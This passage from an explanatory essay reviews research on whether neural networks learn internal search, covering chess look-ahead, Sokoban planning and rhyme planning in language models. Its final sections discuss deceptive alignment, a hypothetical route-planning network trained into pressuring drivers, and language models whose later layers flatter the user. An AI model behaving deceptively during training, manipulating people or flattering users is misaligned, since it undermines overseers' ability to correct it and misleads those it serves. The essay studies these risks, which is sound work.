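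*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats that penalty as one factor among several, but *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from August 2022, considers it decisive. People write short programs because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's, and the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search. Gradient descent instead selects for the weights that do best within a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps. Evaluating a range of candidates would take up computation that could go to better rules of thumb.

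The post makes an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which have few regularities for rules of thumb to exploit. It also doesn't rule out that training could produce a controller with a goal, since its argument is only about comparing candidates.

One reader replied that simplicity matters even with a fixed budget, because more weight settings produce a given simple behavior than a given complicated one, so training from a random setting is more likely to find the simple one. The post's author answered that this argument needs further assumptions. For example, if a network is just one large grid of weights, listing the weights is generally the shortest way to describe its behavior.

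Neither argument settles what training does in practice. The post tentatively predicts that the neural network in AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines the network with a tree search, does not search on its own. This prediction is uncertain because the network learned to imitate the results of a search.

### Computing an answer or having learned it

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* offers useful terms for this disagreement. Direct optimization handles each new problem x by looking for the answer y with the lowest loss L(x, y), a measure of how bad the answer is. Amortized optimization uses many solved problems to train a network, adjusting its weights θ until its output f<sub>θ</sub>(x) is close to the known solutions. Answering a new problem then takes only one calculation of f<sub>θ</sub>(x).

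"Amortized" means that the computation used in training is spread over many later answers. Suppose training takes a million units of computation and each answer afterward takes 1, while working out an answer directly takes 100. After a little over 10,000 problems, the trained system has used less computation in total, including its training, than working out each answer directly.

A SAT solver is a direct optimizer, and a network that picks chess moves in a single forward pass is an amortized one. Many strong systems are both. AlphaGo, for instance, uses learned estimates to choose which moves its search explores.

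Direct and amortized optimizers should fail in different ways. With enough time, a direct optimizer can find an answer unlike any it has produced before. An amortized optimizer's answers to unfamiliar problems depend on how well it generalizes from its training, and extra time doesn't improve them.

In these terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that forms inside a network trained to give amortized answers. Millidge thought a powerful one would have difficulty forming within a single pass through the networks of the time, because a pass has a fixed number of steps and can't loop. It could form more easily across several passes when the output of one becomes the input of the next, as in a language model, which reads what it has already written before choosing the next word.

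### What would count as evidence

Researchers can find several different things in a network, and it is easy to mistake one for another:

| Finding | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Behavior that fits a search | The network solves unfamiliar problems, or does better with more time |
| A representation of the current state | Its internal activity contains the present situation, such as where the boxes are |
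| A predictive model | Its activity or weights contain information about what actions lead to, and its output depends on this |
| A search | It produces several options, and a criterion determines which one survives |

The standard tool for reading a network's activity is a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact, such as the next move, from the numbers inside the network. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

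### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. Given a position, the network computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass through 15 layers. It is still rated above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

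They wanted positions that rules of thumb were unlikely to solve, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which made a direct test possible:

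1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it again on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed. The alteration has to change the strong network's choice but hardly affect the weaker one's.
3. Copy the numbers for one square, at one layer, from the second run into the first, and see how much less likely the right move becomes.

At layer 10, copying the numbers for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) caused an average drop equivalent to going from 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues set aside the altered square and the square where the first move lands, which matter for obvious reasons. Among the other 61 squares, the largest average effect was smaller, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

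They also found a component that often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the right move's probability by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe correctly identified the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

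This is good evidence of prediction, because the network represents a move it hasn't yet had the chance to make, and its present choice depends on that representation. It isn't yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, and following one promising line would produce the same results. The post's claim that such a network doesn't search may therefore still be right, at least if searching means evaluating several candidates.

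A later experiment on the same network shows that looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle layer but was later overtaken by another move. When they repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, the look-ahead was working much as usual, and a probe could still identify the third move up to 79% of the time.

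In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favor safe play, which is sensible in most games. They tested this by shifting the network's activity at a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had failed before and fail 129 that it had solved.

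The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the positions after each move, and in 97% of the forgotten puzzles it rated the right move higher than the one the network had chosen. A search that compared moves by this estimate would have found the solution. So in these positions, the choice of move seems to come from a conflict between look-ahead and rules of thumb rather than from a search that picks the highest-scoring option.

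### Plans in a box-pushing game

Evidence of search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays Sokoban very well after "model-free" training, which means it learns from rewards and has no built-in component for predicting what its actions will do. The network has memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

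Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network and then trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

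Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's plans. They made 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The network took the short route by default. To steer it onto the long one, they added the pattern for "never" to its activity at squares on the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route.

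An attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. Changes to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of attempts on the player's path and 80.6% of attempts on a box's path. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, so the plans affect what the network does.

The network also does better with more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made it wait five steps before moving, its plans matched its later actions more closely, and it solved more levels. Early in training, this benefit appeared at about the same time as readable plans. One would expect direct optimization to improve with extra time, which a table of stored responses can't do.

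Two gaps remained. The probes showed which pushes the network was going to make, but a world model must also cover pushes it doesn't make. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consisted only of examples, such as a route that ran into an obstacle and was replaced by a longer one.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went a long way toward filling both gaps by examining the weights of a similar network. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds its plans roughly like this:

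1. It marks likely pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Its weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another path develop.
4. If two paths leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left.

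To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. One route soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

They also erased the information the channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 lowered the share by 10.5%. When they matched the size of the smaller group by erasing it from only 37 path channels, chosen at random, the share still fell by 41.3%.

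The weights in step 2 contain part of a world model, since they encode where each move leads. Steps 3 and 4 amount to a search, because the network develops several paths and rules some out. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. This is the best-supported of the three cases discussed here, although they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

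It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents its objective, as the definition by internal search requires. Targets attract paths and obstacles repel them, which looks like a criterion, but the path channels don't record a path's length, even though training penalized the network 0.1 points per step. The network usually picks short paths because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

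The search is also specialized. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 Sokoban boards solve a 40-by-40 level, but that level was also Sokoban. This isn't a general search process by Wentworth's standard, which requires the search to work on a broad class of problems.

Memory seems to make such planning easier, as Hubinger and colleagues expected. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best Sokoban network with memory had four layers and outscored the best one without memory, which had eight. A two-layer network with memory began with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up over the next few moves, apparently by continuing its planning from one move to the next.

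### Rhymes in language models

Language models are much larger than these networks, and nobody has described a search inside one in comparable detail. Rhyming couplets offer a simple test of whether they plan at all. The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first line, and a model could select that word before starting the second line or only when it reaches the end.

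*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. The probe results alone would suggest that all three families plan ahead.

In all but one model, however, replacing the activity at the line break with activity from other runs had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break, relying on it instead of the rhyme word from around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five components.

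Gemma-3-27B therefore represents something it will write later, and that representation affects what it writes. This resembles the chess network's look-ahead, but it doesn't show that the model compares possible rhymes. For the other models, the experiment shows only that they contain information about the rhyme.

Language models can also write out their reasoning, considering several options and rejecting some of them. Millidge regards this as a basic form of direct optimization, spread across many forward passes. The behavior is consistent with search, and the model may really be using the text to search. But it doesn't show whether anything similar happens within a single pass, and Taufeeque and colleagues say it is unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

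Finding an algorithm inside a model isn't enough to predict what the model will do. The chess result is one reason for caution. Sandmann and colleagues also cite work on language models in which a correct answer is readable at a middle layer, but later layers replace it with one that repeats errors from the prompt or flatters the user.

### How training can turn a solver into a steering system

The version of Leela in these experiments learned from stored results of earlier searches, so its predictions couldn't affect its training data. It was only a solver during training and began acting in an environment when it was used to play games. The Sokoban networks, by contrast, acted in their environment throughout training.

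Gradient descent can also turn a solver into a steering system during training. In a comment on *Two Senses of "Optimizer"*, Hubinger agreed that a solver won't generally rewrite itself into a steering system, but thought it very likely that training would often produce a solver early on and a steering system later.

Suppose engineers train a network to plan delivery routes, first using stored maps and scoring each route by its length. They then let it send instructions to real drivers and reward it for on-time deliveries. If a small change to the weights makes the instructions sound more urgent, and drivers speed up, the reward rises and training keeps the change. The network doesn't have to want this or work out that it would help, because training supplies the step that Skalse found missing from Bostrom's argument.

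It could do so only because the second stage rewarded real effects. An urgent tone would have earned no reward on the stored maps. Bush and colleagues watched planning develop during training, but their network acted in the game from the start, so the experiment doesn't show a solver becoming a steering system.

The kind of system also affects how it can go wrong. A search with the wrong objective is enough to cause pseudo-alignment, as in the agent that reached red things instead of doors. The Sokoban network has a harmless mismatch of this kind, since its search favors the path that connects first, but its training rewarded the one with the fewest steps.

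Deceptive alignment, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well because it is in training, probably requires a steering system. The system would have to choose its behavior for the effect on its trainers or on its own future weights, and nothing would lead a program that only looks for good answers to do that. Steering alone isn't enough. The Sokoban network, for example, steers its boxes but receives only a picture of the board, so it can't detect that it is being trained.
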